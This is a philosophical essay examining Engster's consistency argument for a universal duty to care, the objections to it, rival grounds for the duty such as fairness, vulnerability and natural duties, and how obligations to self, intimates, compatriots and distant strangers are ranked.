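Engster keeps Gewirth's method but says his own argument rests on dependency rather than on autonomy, as Gewirth's does. Gewirth's agent has projects and first demands that others not interfere with them. The person in Engster's argument can't manage alone, so she demands help from the start. An infant can demand help long before she has projects, and so can someone with a profound intellectual disability. Engster therefore treats care for disabled people as a central case of the duty, although it is an awkward case for many moral theories.

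### Engster's five steps

In slightly simplified form, Engster argues as follows:

1. We can assume that people value their survival, their basic capabilities and freedom from pain, unless they explicitly indicate otherwise.
2. Everyone depends on other people for these things.
3. Because people value these things, they necessarily claim care from others when they are in need.
4. In claiming care, they imply that capable people ought to help people in need, when they can do so consistently with their other caring obligations.
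5. Everyone must therefore recognise other people's claims to care as valid, and should try to meet them when able to.

Engster gives the example of a drowning person who calls for help. Suppose Ana has swum too far out and a current is keeping her from the shore.

In step 1, Engster claims only that people treat survival as good, not that it is good. His evidence is that they feed themselves, use their abilities and avoid pain every day, which they wouldn't do if they didn't value the results. Ana, for example, is fighting to keep her head above water before she thinks of shouting, and infants cling, suckle and cry. For people who are asleep or unconscious, Engster relies on what they did when they were awake and on what we generally know about human beings.

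Engster's argument relies on a strong presumption that people value their survival unless they indicate otherwise, whereas Gewirth wanted a judgement that no agent could avoid. A dying man who has refused further treatment, for example, may no longer value his survival. This probably doesn't damage the argument much, because he valued it for most of his life and made claims on other people during that time.

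Step 2 states the fact that Ana can't get back to land this afternoon without help. Most people never come close to drowning, so Engster needs other facts to cover everyone. The main one is that no infant survives without care. Adults also fall ill and grow old, and if nobody cared for anyone, society would end within a generation.

Engster can't allow exceptions to the claim that everyone has depended on others, because someone who never had might never have claimed care, and the argument would not apply to them. So he considers the stories about children raised by wolves. He cites the philosopher Mary Midgley, who found the evidence slight and doubted that any wolf could do the physical work of bringing up a human child. He adds that the children in these stories never developed most of their basic capabilities. Ana, then, had depended on people for years before she went near the sea.

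**What Ana claims.** When Ana shouts for help, Engster takes her to be asserting that other people *should* help her. This introduces "ought" into the argument. Engster reports it as part of a claim that Ana can hardly avoid making, rather than deriving it from the facts about drowning. Nobody on the beach has to agree with her yet. Engster uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's term "aspirational" to distinguish her claim from a valid claim of right.

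A lot depends on whether she is really making a claim and not just a request. If I ask a stranger for a cigarette and he says no, I may be disappointed, but he hasn't wronged me. If a man on the pier looks at Ana and goes on eating his chips, she will be outraged, and her outrage is hard to explain unless she thinks he ought to help. Engster believes that even infants make demands that go beyond pleas for kindness. He quotes Nussbaum, who says that a baby reacts angrily to a carer's failure as if "some right of its own had been slighted". The evidence is weaker here, because babies also scream when they are overtired. Unfortunately for Engster, everyone has been a baby and few people have nearly drowned, so he needs the weaker case more. (Adults can also deny that they make any such claim, as Chadha-Sridhar objects.)

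In step 4, Engster states a general principle that Ana's claim implies. If the man on the pier asks why he should help, she can answer that she is drowning and he can reach the lifebuoy. She can't appeal to who she is, since he has never heard of her. Her reason would also apply to anyone else who was drowning and anyone else who could reach a lifebuoy.

By itself, this gives only a principle of rescue, while Engster's principle covers need in general, including a child's need to learn to talk. But if step 3 is right about children, Ana also claimed food, nursing and teaching when she was small. Those earlier claims extend the principle from emergencies to ordinary care.

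The following winter, Ana is walking beside a canal, late for a train, when an old man she has never seen before slips off the edge of a lock and shouts for help. A lifebuoy is hanging on the wall next to her. Engster holds that she must recognise the man's claim as valid, because he is appealing to the same principle she appealed to in the sea. She should also try to help him, as long as this doesn't put her in significant danger and none of Engster's other limits on the duty apply. This final step is the *principle of consistent dependency*.

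If Ana insists she has no reason to help and walks on, she holds both that capable people ought to help those in need and that she, a capable person, needn't help this one. Engster says people who do this violate the principle of noncontradiction and behave hypocritically. More seriously, in his view, they implicitly renounce the web of caring on which their own lives depend.

Consistency requires Ana to accept that the man's claim is valid, but it doesn't make her reach for the lifebuoy. She could admit that she ought to help and still run for her train, which would be selfish but not illogical. She would then be doing wrong by a standard she has accepted, and we can't expect an argument to establish more than that.

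Ana isn't repaying the old man, who wasn't on the beach and has never done anything for her. Even if nobody had rescued her and the current had carried her onto a sandbank, she would still have shouted, and on Engster's account the shout commits her. People therefore owe care to those who will never be able to care for anyone, such as severely disabled infants, because the infants make the same kind of claim that everyone else has made.

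### Why the claim isn't only on family

Suppose Ana's brother Luis was on the beach and she shouted his name. Her principle might then have been that brothers ought to help their sisters. She could throw Luis a rope in return and leave the old man in the canal to his own relatives.

Engster accepts that people often justify their claims by appealing to family ties or group loyalty, but he gives two reasons why they are also committed to the general principle. One is that any capable person could meet our needs, and we can't know in advance who that will be. If Luis has gone back to the car, Ana will shout to the man on the pier and expect him to help. Her tie to Luis explains why she called him first, but it isn't her whole reason for thinking that somebody should come. Engster says that the general justification "always lingers just behind" the particular ones.

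Engster's other reason is that carers need care too. Luis can swim out only if someone else watches his small daughter, and both he and Ana may need a third person to pull them in and an ambulance crew to treat them. Those people depend on others in turn. When Ana claims help from her brother, she therefore also claims help for both of them from people she has never met. At the most general level, Engster thinks, she is claiming that all capable people ought to help everyone in need, since otherwise there would be no society and nobody to help her.

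This appeal to a web of carers seems weaker than the appeal to uncertainty, or at least less direct. Ana could want care for Luis and the people who support him without wanting it for anyone unconnected with her. In a modern city, the web may include nearly everybody, but that depends on how people organise their lives. Uncertainty about who will be nearby matters even in a small village, because it concerns what Ana is prepared to say to whoever turns up.

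Even so, uncertainty mainly shows who ought to *give* help. To show that other people ought to receive it, Engster adds that Ana must include "others like me with similar needs" to be consistent. Step 4 therefore already includes part of the argument of step 5.

### From a prudential claim to a moral one

Engster says our claims on others remain unjustified until the last step. Ana shouted because she wanted to live, so her claim is prudential, like the burglar's claim to be left alone. The people on the beach might think it would be very good to save her, but so far they have no necessary reason to do it.

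Her call for care becomes a moral claim when she can justify it to the people who hear it. She can point out to the man on the pier that he has also called on others for care on the same ground. He can't dismiss that ground without also dismissing his own past claims.

Gewirth locates this change within one person's reasoning, when the burglar realises that the householder is also an agent. Engster's argument needs at least two people, each with a history of dependency, and the claim gets its force from the hearer's own history. A being who had never needed anyone could ignore Ana without inconsistency, though Engster would reply that no human being is like this.

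The later argument still contains a condition, since Engster says that we claim care "insofar as we value our survival". But this condition is much harder to escape than the one in 2004, because almost everyone wants to stay alive, whereas plenty of people have little interest in living in a moral community. Meeting the condition once also seems to be enough. If Ana becomes a hermit and loses all interest in other people, she will still have claimed care as a baby and when she was in the water.

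Engster calls the result a natural duty, which ordinarily means a duty people have without having done anything to take it on. Yet he also writes that every living person, by claiming care, "has obligated himself or herself" to help others. This makes the duty sound a little more like a promise, although people first claim care as infants, before they can talk.

### The circle

Engster admits that his argument has a "circular quality" and says he intended it. Ana has a duty to the old man because she appealed to the people on the beach. They had a duty to her because they had appealed to others, and so on back through the generations. Engster allows that someone in evolutionary history may have made the first claim for care, and that someone else may have met it out of sheer benevolence. He doesn't think this matters now, because everyone alive has made such claims.

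Engster accepts the circularity in his argument because he thinks that moral obligations come from people's relations with one another as dependent creatures, rather than from an abstract quality such as autonomy or self-consciousness. If he based the argument on something external, such as human dignity, he would also be relying on the kind of foundation that he criticised in Nussbaum.

In the first three steps, Engster describes what people value, what they depend on and what they claim, without assuming that anyone actually owes them care. His argument therefore doesn't seem to be circular in the bad sense, where a premise already contains the conclusion. He thus avoids the mistake he found in Nussbaum and Finnis.

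Engster hasn't shown that the principle everyone appeals to is true. Suppose each child in a group has once insisted that whoever finds a sweet must hand over half of it. Any of them who later found a sweet and refused to share it would be a hypocrite, but this doesn't prove that finders ought to share. Perhaps the children have all been asking for too much, and in the same way everyone may have claimed more care than anyone owed them.

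Gewirth's argument has the same limit, and Engster can give the same answer. He tells Ana what her claims commit her to, but she still has to decide what to do at the canal. To reject the conclusion, she would have to take back her earlier claims and say that the man on the pier would have done nothing wrong by letting her drown.

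## Objections to the argument and other grounds for the duty

Engster's critics question whether Ana, or anyone else, has ever made the kind of claim that would commit her to stopping at the canal. Few of them would defend her if she walked past. Hardly anyone disputes that people value their survival and have depended on others for it. The objections begin at step 3, where Engster moves from what people need to what they claim.

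### Whether needing help means claiming it

Gewirth faced this problem first, because his burglar's claim to freedom and well-being starts out as merely prudential. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, he calls a judgement moral only if the person making it is concerned to uphold other people's interests as well as their own.

The philosopher E. J. Bond objected in 1980 that logic can't turn a prudential reason into a moral one. If the burglar has a self-interested reason to demand that people leave him alone, the householder has the same kind of reason to demand that he leave her alone, but that gives him no reason to care about her demand. Bond also thought that a claim to a right makes sense only if some moral principle already supports it, in which case Gewirth had assumed what he meant to prove. Gewirth answered that he needed no such principle, because each agent has to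 accept the right from his own point of view or contradict himself.

Beyleveld, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, says that critics often mistake where the argument starts. His premise is about what an agent, Agnes, must accept in order to understand herself as someone who acts. She must accept that if she wants something and can't get it without a certain means, she ought to secure the means or give up the goal. Since she needs some things, such as life and mental balance, whatever her goals are, she must hold that she ought to defend them against interference that she doesn't want. If Gewirth had instead argued that another agent, Brian, has a right to freedom because Agnes needs *her* freedom, he would have made an obvious mistake, since Agnes may not need Brian to be free at all.

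Beyleveld has several arguments that this commits Agnes to claiming a right. One is that she can't keep what she ought to defend if Brian takes it, so to be consistent she has to hold that he ought not to take it. Another is that she must oppose his interference, and no judgement short of claiming a right would require her to.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reconstructs Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs, and finds it valid after minor fixes, so the conclusion seems to follow if the premises are true. The program can't determine whether a person who needs something really does claim a right to it.

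Beyleveld's point about opposition doesn't quite settle this. A chess player opposes losing her queen and would be foolish not to defend it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. Beyleveld could reply that she can stop playing chess, whereas nobody can act without the conditions of action. That's true, but it seems to show only that people oppose some losses more strongly than others. Two shipwrecked sailors may fight over a plank that will hold only one of them, and each may think the other is doing just what he would expect.

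Engster's position is easier to defend than Gewirth's in one way, because he can point to how people in need behave and doesn't have to derive a claim from need by logic alone. But he has to show that these people claim help, not only freedom from interference. Beyleveld gave a chapter of his book on Gewirth to rights to assistance, and even some defenders of Gewirth's argument don't believe that it supports such rights.

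Suppose a man who prides himself on his independence breaks his leg on a moorland path in winter. He asks a passing farmer for a lift and adds, apparently sincerely, that she doesn't owe him anything. Engster would say that the man's actions matter more than his beliefs, but people can ask for a lift whether or not they think they have a right to it.

His reaction would reveal more if the farmer, knowing that he would probably freeze, shrugged and drove off. If he thought she had behaved badly, he had expected more of her than he said, but if he thought only that he had been unlucky, he never made the claim that Engster attributes to him. Nearly everyone would presumably think she had behaved badly, so step 3 is probably true of nearly all adults. Engster makes a stronger claim when he says that we all *necessarily* make claims on others.

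### What infants commit adults to

Many adults have never been stranded on a moor or swept out to sea. To include them, Engster relies on infancy.

A baby has no idea of what anyone ought to do. Engster can allow this, since he looks at what an action implies rather than what the person believes. A worse problem is that people can change their minds. A boy of five may insist that his parents ought to give him ice cream every night. If at forty he thinks he was wrong, he can refuse his own son without contradicting himself, because the principle of noncontradiction only rules out believing something and its denial at the same time. So even if a baby does claim care, the adult he becomes could withdraw the claim.

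The argument therefore has to be about what adults think now, though infancy is still useful as a test. Suppose the man of forty had been abandoned by his parents in his first year, and the neighbours had heard him crying from hunger and ignored him. We can ask him whether the neighbours would have done anything wrong. If he says yes, he believes today that capable people ought to help someone who needs it and has nothing to offer in return, and that belief commits him whatever his crying meant.

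Anca Gheaus (2010), a philosopher who reviewed *The Heart of Justice*, describes another way someone might avoid the duty to care. Parents owe their children care because they are responsible for their children's existence. The children didn't choose to exist, so they incur no duty by being looked after. As adults, people get care as a gift, buy it, or exchange it informally for other favours. On this view, none of the care anyone has received creates a duty to care for strangers.

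The objection slightly misses Engster's argument, which bases the duty on having claimed care, not on having received it. But a critic can easily restate it. If children's claims to care are claims on their parents, the principle behind them may be only that people ought to look after the children they bring into the world. A childless person can accept that principle without owing care to anyone.

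Engster accepts something very similar about animals. He argues that people who make an animal dependent on them contradict themselves if they then refuse to meet its needs, because they recognise that meeting those needs is good. This reasoning would also explain why parents owe care to their children, without appealing to a universal duty. He also insists that our desire to survive commits us only to a fairly narrow principle, that we should care for creatures that necessarily depend on human care, as human beings do, and not for every creature in need. Someone who accepts this may wonder why the desire doesn't commit us to an even narrower principle.

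Beyleveld defends an argument of Gewirth's that helps here. If Agnes says that she has her rights only because of some special characteristic, she must accept that she would have no rights if she lost it. Similarly, a man who says that only his parents owed him care must accept that nobody would have owed him care if they had died soon after his birth. He can accept this without contradicting himself, but very few people believe it about orphans, and it is even harder to believe when one imagines being the orphan.

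Gheaus prefers to reply more directly that people should get care because they need it, whether or not they have been responsible. This would protect both the orphan and a man who has gambled away the money for his old age. She adds that if need alone entitles people to care, it is unclear why they should settle for anything less than some kind of equal distribution, a conclusion Engster wants to avoid. Her reply would also make his consistency argument largely unnecessary, because the old man's need would already explain why Ana has to help him.

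### The person who pays for everything

Chadha-Sridhar imagines someone who says he demands no care from other people and so isn't obligated to care for them. Or he may say that he will pay for any care he needs and doesn't claim that anyone is obligated to help him. She thinks this position may be immoral, because it ignores a basic natural duty, but not illogical.

Martin, a hypothetical man, is healthy, rich and well insured, and he has already chosen an expensive nursing home. A defender of Engster could reply that Martin can hire nurses only because other people raised them. This reply isn't very effective, because Martin can say that he pays the nurses a good wage and that what they owe their parents is their own business.

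Martin has more trouble with cases in which he can't offer to pay. If he collapses in the street, somebody has to notice him, put him on his side and call an ambulance before he can pay anyone. A stranger might do this in the hope of a reward. But suppose several people see him and step over him. To be consistent, Martin has to say that they did nothing wrong. If he really believes this, about himself and everyone else who collapses in the street, he can leave the old man in the canal without contradicting himself.

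Chadha-Sridhar seems to be right that a person can coherently refuse the duty, though she perhaps makes refusing sound easier than it is. Someone who says he asks nothing of others is usually thinking of hospital bills, and has not considered what he would expect of strangers if he were lying unconscious on the pavement.

### The repair by fairness

Chadha-Sridhar thinks that the appeal to consistency fails unless another moral principle supports it, and that the most plausible candidate is fairness. As philosophers usually state it, the principle of fairness requires people who benefit from a cooperative scheme and voluntarily draw on it to contribute their fair share to maintaining it. Annette Baier, who condemned living off other people's caring, can be read as applying this principle to care. Everyone relies on a common practice of caring for their survival and well-being, so everyone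 who can should do some of the work. On this account, Martin is a free rider who relies on other people's caring without doing his share, but he doesn't contradict himself.

Chadha-Sridhar gives three reasons why this repair fails. One is that people have duties of fairness only if they have accepted benefits voluntarily, since otherwise we could place our neighbours under an obligation by sending them presents they never asked for. But some people received care only as small children, when they weren't aware of accepting anything. Others, such as patients without mental capacity, need a great deal of care and can't accept it voluntarily.

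Another objection is that people who did accept care voluntarily may say they have already settled the debt, or that they never received what the scheme was supposed to provide. Martin, for example, paid his carers. A woman who grew up neglected can say she received no care when she needed it, and ask why she should give anything back. These answers may be selfish, but Chadha-Sridhar thinks they are valid replies to an argument from fairness.

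Her remaining reason is that if the duty is a return for benefits, people who have used less care should owe less of it. A fit adult who has hardly seen a doctor since childhood would owe less than someone who has been ill for years. This seems backwards, because the fit adult is usually much better able to help. People also have some control over which of their needs become pressing and when, and they could use it to reduce what others can claim from them.

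A defender of fairness could answer this last objection by basing each person's share on their ability to contribute. Income taxes can pay for hospitals without anyone asking how often each taxpayer has been ill. But then the benefits people have received no longer determine what they owe, and the defender still hasn't answered the objections about the neglected woman and the person who had care only as a baby.

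Chadha-Sridhar treats the fairness argument and Engster's argument as two kinds of "voluntarism", meaning that both trace the duty to things people have voluntarily done. She allows that "coherentism" may be a more precise name for Engster's view, but holds that it has to rely on fairness in the end. This doesn't seem quite right, because the neglected woman called for care as a child just as other children do, and on Engster's account it doesn't matter that nobody came. Nor does it matter how often people have needed help, since someone who has called for help once has appealed to the same principle as someone who has called a hundred times, and owes just as much. At least two of the three objections to the fairness argument therefore don't apply to Engster's argument, which the fairness argument was meant to repair.

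### Goodin on vulnerability

All these arguments base Ana's duty on her own past, but it may be better to base it on the need of the old man in the water.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin took this approach in 1985, arguing that spouses, parents and children have duties to one another because they are vulnerable to one another. At that time philosophers usually thought of duties to particular people on the model of promises, which people make voluntarily. Goodin argued that this model describes families poorly, since nobody promises to look after their ageing parents, for example.

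But people are also vulnerable to strangers. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin therefore rejects the common assumption that strangers deserve only what is left after family and friends have had their share. He considers state welfare services morally equivalent to the help people give their relatives, and extends the same reasoning to foreigners and future generations.

This approach easily explains Martin's duty to help the old man. It doesn't matter whether Martin has ever asked for anything, because the old man's life depends on what Martin does in the next two minutes. The approach also doesn't require interpreting babies' cries. Goodin can explain duties to both relatives and strangers with a single principle, whereas Gheaus's imagined critic recognises only the duties of parents.

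The disadvantage is that Goodin doesn't explain why other people's vulnerability should matter to us. Engster made this complaint in *Rethinking Care Theory*, and Chadha-Sridhar agrees. The old man can't climb out by himself, but by Hume's Law no duty follows from that fact alone. This objection is a little harsh on Goodin. He does have a moral principle, that we should protect people who are vulnerable to us, and Engster acknowledges that Goodin never offered it as a foundation for care theory. Eva Kittay and Grace Clement used it that way later. Still, Goodin gives no argument for the principle to someone who doesn't accept it.

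Vulnerability is also a very broad concept. A novelist is vulnerable to a reviewer, and a man who proposes marriage is vulnerable to the woman he asks, but neither the reviewer nor the woman has a duty to respond favorably. In Chadha-Sridhar's example, a shopper's choice at the supermarket may harm a farmer in another country. Goodin needs an account of which interests matter most to determine which of these people has a claim to what, and Engster's three aims could serve as one.

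Other writers use vulnerability to support a duty of the state. In the Blog of the APA's *Understanding the Duty to Care* (2024), the legal theorist Martha Fineman points out that everyone lives within institutions for health, social welfare and finance. Governments can't avoid making and monitoring the law behind these institutions, so they are responsible for making the institutions respond to people's vulnerability. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the state should leave people alone. But it doesn't establish what Ana should do at the canal, since she isn't responsible for the country's institutions.

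### Natural duties to help

Other philosophers say that Ana has a natural duty to help the old man, whatever she has claimed in the past.

Miller, who argued that care ethics needs a universal duty, finds one in Immanuel Kant's principle of beneficence. Kant held that we can't rationally will a world in which people ignore one another's needs, because we are needy ourselves and might come to want the help that such a world would deny us. Engster's argument is similar, but it rests on what Martin has claimed rather than on what he could will. A Kantian can therefore ignore Martin's history, because even if he has paid for everything so far, he can't be sure that he always will.

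Kantians usually regard beneficence as an *imperfect* duty, which leaves people some freedom to choose when and whom to help. This fits charitable giving quite well but not the canal case, where the old man needs Ana's help now and she can't excuse herself by saying that she helps other people at weekends. A Kantian can reply that this freedom does not apply in emergencies, but has to explain why. Martin might say that he is willing to risk being left alone. Kant would call this irrational, and Martin would have to disagree with him about what reason requires.

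Collins relies less on a theory of reason. Under her dependency principle, you have a responsibility to fulfil someone's important interest when it is unfulfilled, you are capable of fulfilling it, and doing so would not be too burdensome. Engster describes this as a version of the principle of rescue, on which utilitarians such as Peter Singer also rely. Many people who have never heard of care ethics could accept Collins's principle. It applies to Martin regardless of what he has claimed or paid for.

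It is less clear what could persuade someone who rejects Collins's principle. Collins distinguishes what a rescuer thinks from what justifies the rescue. Someone who sees a toddler drowning in a shallow pond should just pull her out. Afterwards, we might justify the rescue by the value of human life, or by the fact that the rescuer would want someone to save him if they easily could. The second reason is very similar to Engster's. Collins objected that Tronto's principle doesn't explain why we should care. A sceptic could say the same of Collins's, although hers is much clearer about when it applies.

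Chadha-Sridhar agrees with Miller and Collins that there is a natural duty, but thinks they haven't explained why people owe care to some individuals more than others. If the duty is simply to help anyone in need, why must a mother feed her own child? A millionaire might be better placed to do it, but feeding the child is still the mother's responsibility.

Chadha-Sridhar's solution is that relationships *trigger* the duty. She takes this idea from the philosopher David Enoch, who distinguishes two ways of giving someone a reason. If a friend asks you to read her paper, she creates a new reason for you to read it. But you already have a reason to buy less milk if the price goes up, and a grocer who raises the price only changes the facts so that this reason applies. In the same way, on her account, everyone already has a duty to meet compelling needs when the burden of doing so is reasonable,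 but the duty takes effect only when somebody depends on them.

This dependency can arise by accident, as when someone finds a stranger bleeding and nobody else is around. It can also come from social and legal norms. In one of Chadha-Sridhar's examples, two strangers live in the same city, and one of them can't walk. The other owes this person no daily care, but should do their share toward public support for people in that position. Then the two meet on a dating website, fall in love and move in together. If the partner who can't walk now goes without food, other people can fairly hold the other partner to account. The relationship has made that partner the person who must act on a duty they already had.

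Chadha-Sridhar adds that grossly unjust arrangements don't trigger the duty. If a society's laws required women to care for men but not men to care for women, a woman who refused to obey them would deserve praise. Presumably she would still have to help a man she found bleeding in the road, because that duty wouldn't depend on the unjust law.

This account explains duties to family better than Miller's or Collins's does. It also avoids violating Hume's Law, because the relationship only activates a duty that already exists. The role of relationships is less clear when strangers meet. If an old man depends on Ana whenever she sees that he needs help and she can give it, the relationship adds almost nothing to his need and her ability. If dependency requires more, some people whose needs we know about, such as famine victims overseas, may have no claim on us as individuals.

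The natural duty also rests on intuition. Chadha-Sridhar describes a passer-by who meets a famished child and throws a loaf of bread in the bin. She expects us to agree that he deserves blame, and we do. But Engster would have to reject this appeal to intuition too, by the standard he applied to Nussbaum's appeal to dignity.

### Engster's move from dependency to vulnerability

In *Care Ethics, Dependency, and Vulnerability* (2019), Engster rebuilt the argument from consistency around vulnerability. Care theorists had been debating whether dependency or vulnerability better explains our duties. He had already said in 2005 that consistency could supply the reason missing from Goodin's account. Everyone is vulnerable, and consistency is meant to explain why we must respond to vulnerability in others.

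Basing the argument on vulnerability instead of dependency has clear advantages. Dependency comes and goes, and the only period of it that everyone has been through is early childhood, which ended long ago for most adults. Vulnerability lasts for a whole life, so the argument can appeal to Martin's situation now instead of to what he demanded as an infant. This also weakens the objection that his parents owed him whatever care he had as a child, because even if they did, they may not be around when he collapses.

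But vulnerability makes step 3 more difficult in another way. When Ana shouted from the sea, she made a claim, or at least did something we can reasonably interpret as one. A person who is merely vulnerable hasn't yet called for help. To get from his vulnerability to a claim, we have to say what he *would* demand if something happened to him, or what he now thinks others should do in that event. We can reasonably ask him this, but he can still give Martin's answer.

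Chadha-Sridhar says that her criticism applies to the appeal to consistency, whether Engster combines it with dependency or with vulnerability. She is right that changing from dependency to vulnerability doesn't remove her main objection. Someone who is vulnerable, knows it, and sincerely thinks that nobody would wrong him by leaving him to die has not contradicted himself. But the change does make his position harder to hold, because he can no longer say that he needed other people only in the past.

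### Which steps stand

These objections leave steps 1 and 2 largely unaffected. Step 3 fails as a claim about what every human being necessarily demands, but it still holds as the claim that nearly every adult believes others would wrong him by walking away when they could easily save him.

Step 4 holds for most of these people too. They could try to base their claims on something narrower than need, such as family, nationality or the ability to pay. But they would then have to accept that nobody has to help them when they lack that narrower ground, and few would accept this if they imagined themselves as the orphan or the man on the pavement. If they don't accept it, step 5 follows, and they must recognise other people's claims as valid.

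Engster's argument is therefore conditional again, though it now depends on a belief that is much more common than the wish to live in a moral community, which he relied on in 2004. Beyleveld has a similar fallback argument for Gewirth's principle. He says that even if the critics were right about the main argument, anyone who believes that all agents deserve equal concern and respect would still have to accept the principle. Beyleveld calls such arguments "dialectically contingent" because they start from a belief that a person might not have.

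This kind of argument can show Ana that she should stop at the canal, since she thought the man on the pier ought to help her, but it can't show Martin that he should stop if he really expects nothing from anyone. To say that Martin acts wrongly, we have to hold that the old man's need gives Martin a duty whether he agrees or not. Engster hoped to avoid starting from such a duty, but he could adopt one without giving up the rest of his theory. He could still use the argument from consistency with everyone who, unlike Martin, would expect a stranger to stop for them.

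## Who owes care to whom, and in what order

If Ana should have stopped at the canal because capable people ought to help people in need, she seems to owe the same help to hundreds of millions of others. She can't help them all, and if she tried, she would help most of them badly. Engster therefore limits the burden that helping may place on anyone, and he ranks the people who have a claim on each carer.

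### What helping may cost

Under the principle of consistent dependency, people should try to provide care when they can do so without significant danger to themselves, seriously compromising their long-term well-being, or undermining their ability to care for others who depend on them. Engster derives both the duty and its limits from this principle. When Ana shouted from the sea, she appealed to the idea that people in need ought to get care, but the man on the pier has needs too, and hers don't outweigh his. If he can't swim, she should be able to understand why he throws the lifebuoy and stays where he is.

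Engster words the danger limit in two ways. He writes that a person in need can't expect others to face "extreme danger", but that the duty to care stops at "significant danger". Suppose a man has fainted in a smoky hallway, and whoever drags him out runs a small but real risk of serious burns. That danger is arguably significant but not extreme, so the man could expect a rescue that nobody had a duty to attempt. Engster probably intended no difference. "Significant" is the safer reading because it appears in his formal statement of the duty. It also makes his duty less demanding than Gewirth's, which excuses people only from sacrifices comparable to the harm they would prevent, so burnt hands wouldn't excuse someone from preventing a death.

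Chadha-Sridhar, who accepts a similar limit, points out that it can't exclude every burden. Rescuing a baby from a pond makes the rescuer wet, and taking an injured spouse to hospital costs money. She thinks the duty ends when it would leave the carer significantly worse off. In her example, a family hires a carer for their chronically ill daughter. The carer accepts low wages because she is fond of the family, but they later run out of money to pay her. The carer is then permitted to leave, since staying would mean giving up her income and any other job.

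Most people would think the girl's parents can't leave for the same reason. Chadha-Sridhar allows for this by saying that people in very close relationships may have to bear very heavy burdens. Engster states the same limits for everyone. Read literally, they would let a father stop caring for his disabled son once it had seriously damaged his own prospects. It seems better to say that the father then has a claim to relief but may stop only when somebody else takes over.

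### The order

In *Rethinking Care Theory*, Engster ranks each person's duties of care as follows:

1. Oneself.
2. Intimates, people with whom one has some other special relationship, and strangers in emergencies.
3. Compatriots and fellow members of one's communities.
4. Distant strangers.

Engster puts the people near us first because he thinks care works better when particular people are responsible for particular others, not because those near us matter more. A mother may know that her daughter goes quiet when she is in pain, which even a kind stranger would probably miss. Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, mentions a possible "rule of universal partiality", for example that everyone ought to take care of his own children. Such a rule is impartial between children, although parents follow it by favouring their own.

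Putting oneself first may look odd in a theory of care, but people who never eat or sleep soon can't help anyone else. Critics of Noddings had already complained that her ideal carer looked like a martyr or a servant. The priority covers only the three aims of care, so Ana may eat before she feeds others, but she can't make them wait while she finishes a film.

An order that rests on effectiveness has a well-known problem. Utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick also argued that people should look after their own friends and families, partly because natural affection leads them to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains that this argument makes special duties merely derivative. If a woman could do slightly more good by helping a stranger, and nothing else were at stake, she would have no reason to prefer her friend, yet most people believe that the friendship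 is itself a reason.

Engster can answer part of this. Assigning carers works only if people stick to their assignments, so a parent shouldn't keep looking for a child she could help more. But this doesn't explain why neglecting one's own child seems like a betrayal and not just a failure to do an assigned job. He could add that parents made their child dependent, which is how he explains duties to pets. That explanation wouldn't cover friends or one's own ageing parents.

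The utilitarian Peter Singer argues that we should value loved ones and distant strangers similarly, and he gives 40% of his income to strangers through charities. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments permitted, and remarked that "it is different when it's your mother" (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young 2020). On Engster's order of obligations, he did nothing wrong. Singer (2004), defending his view against critics who put family and compatriots first, quotes one who complained of the "flatness of his map of obligation". Engster does rank our obligations to different people, but he could still agree with Singer that a distant stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's.

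The priority of compatriots is perhaps the least secure part of the order. Goodin notes that states must treat foreigners better than their own citizens in some respects. A government may conscript its citizens, tax them when they live abroad, or dam a river to the disadvantage of those living downstream, but it may not do these things to foreigners abroad. These examples don't contradict Engster, because they concern what a state may impose on people, whereas he ranks claims to help. But Goodin also argues that some further feature, which foreigners may sometimes share, matters morally rather than nationality itself. Engster's own reason has the same implication, since a doctor who lives on a border may be best placed to treat the people on the other side of it.

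### A sick child, a neighbour and a famine

Luis, Ana's brother, is at home one evening with his six-year-old daughter, who has a fever. He hears a thud and finds that the old man from the flat opposite, whom he barely knows, has collapsed on the landing. A letter asking for £30 for famine relief is on the kitchen table.

Engster puts Luis's daughter, an intimate, and the neighbour, a stranger in an emergency, in the same group, so Luis can't decide whom to help from the ranking alone. He has to use Engster's limits on the duty to care. If his daughter is asleep with an ordinary fever, he can leave her for ten minutes without undermining her care, and he must go to the neighbour. If she is struggling to breathe, he should stay with her, but he can still call an ambulance for the neighbour and shout for someone downstairs.

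The cost limits don't always settle such conflicts. Goodin retells a story by the eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin, in which your house is on fire and you can save either your mother or a visiting public benefactor. Godwin chose the benefactor and asked, "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'". Few people have agreed with him. But an intimate and a stranger in an emergency are again in the same group, and if your mother is healthy and independent, no cost limit favours her. You are also probably no better at carrying your mother out of a fire than at carrying a visitor. Engster could rank intimates first within the group, but he would need a reason other than effectiveness.

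The famine appeal comes last, but it hardly competes with the other two, because Luis can send the money in the morning and the order only applies when duties conflict. He also can't put off the appeal by saying that he needs the £30 for his daughter's piano lessons. He may pay for the lessons, but they serve none of the basic needs or capabilities, so they aren't a duty of care that outranks the famine. Engster quotes Tronto's warning that care ethics could become an argument that "everyone should cultivate one's own garden". Engster's order doesn't permit this once the people closest to us have what they need.

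It is harder to say how much Luis must give. He won't miss £30, but another letter will come next week. *Islands in a Sea of Obligation* asks whether a duty to help at the scene of an accident implies a duty to contribute to famine relief, when in both cases someone will die unless you act. One obstacle is uncertainty about whether aid will do more harm than good. Another is that people need to accept some duties and reject others for their lives to be meaningful. Under Engster's theory, Luis need not give so much that he seriously damages his long-term well-being, but he could give away a good deal before reaching that limit.

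A starving person is also plainly in an emergency, yet he ranks below the neighbour. A better explanation than distance is that Luis is alone on the landing, while millions of people could respond to the appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that nearness matters only because it affects what people can do, and that someone far away who could save a drowning man by pressing a button would have the same duty as someone beside the water. Making a bank transfer is a little like pressing that button, so distance alone is a poor reason to rank the starving person lower.

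### When everyone waits for someone else

That difference can also leave people without help. Chadha-Sridhar describes a hungry child whom three people in the community could all feed. Each assumes that one of the others will do it, or asks why he should when the others have just as much of a duty, so the child goes hungry. She calls this the *allocation problem*. Severe poverty raises the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Responsibility and Severe Poverty*, Wenar (2006) contrasts severe poverty with the Rwandan massacres, where nobody needs a theory to identify those responsible. It is much less clear who, if anyone, has the responsibility to act on severe poverty.

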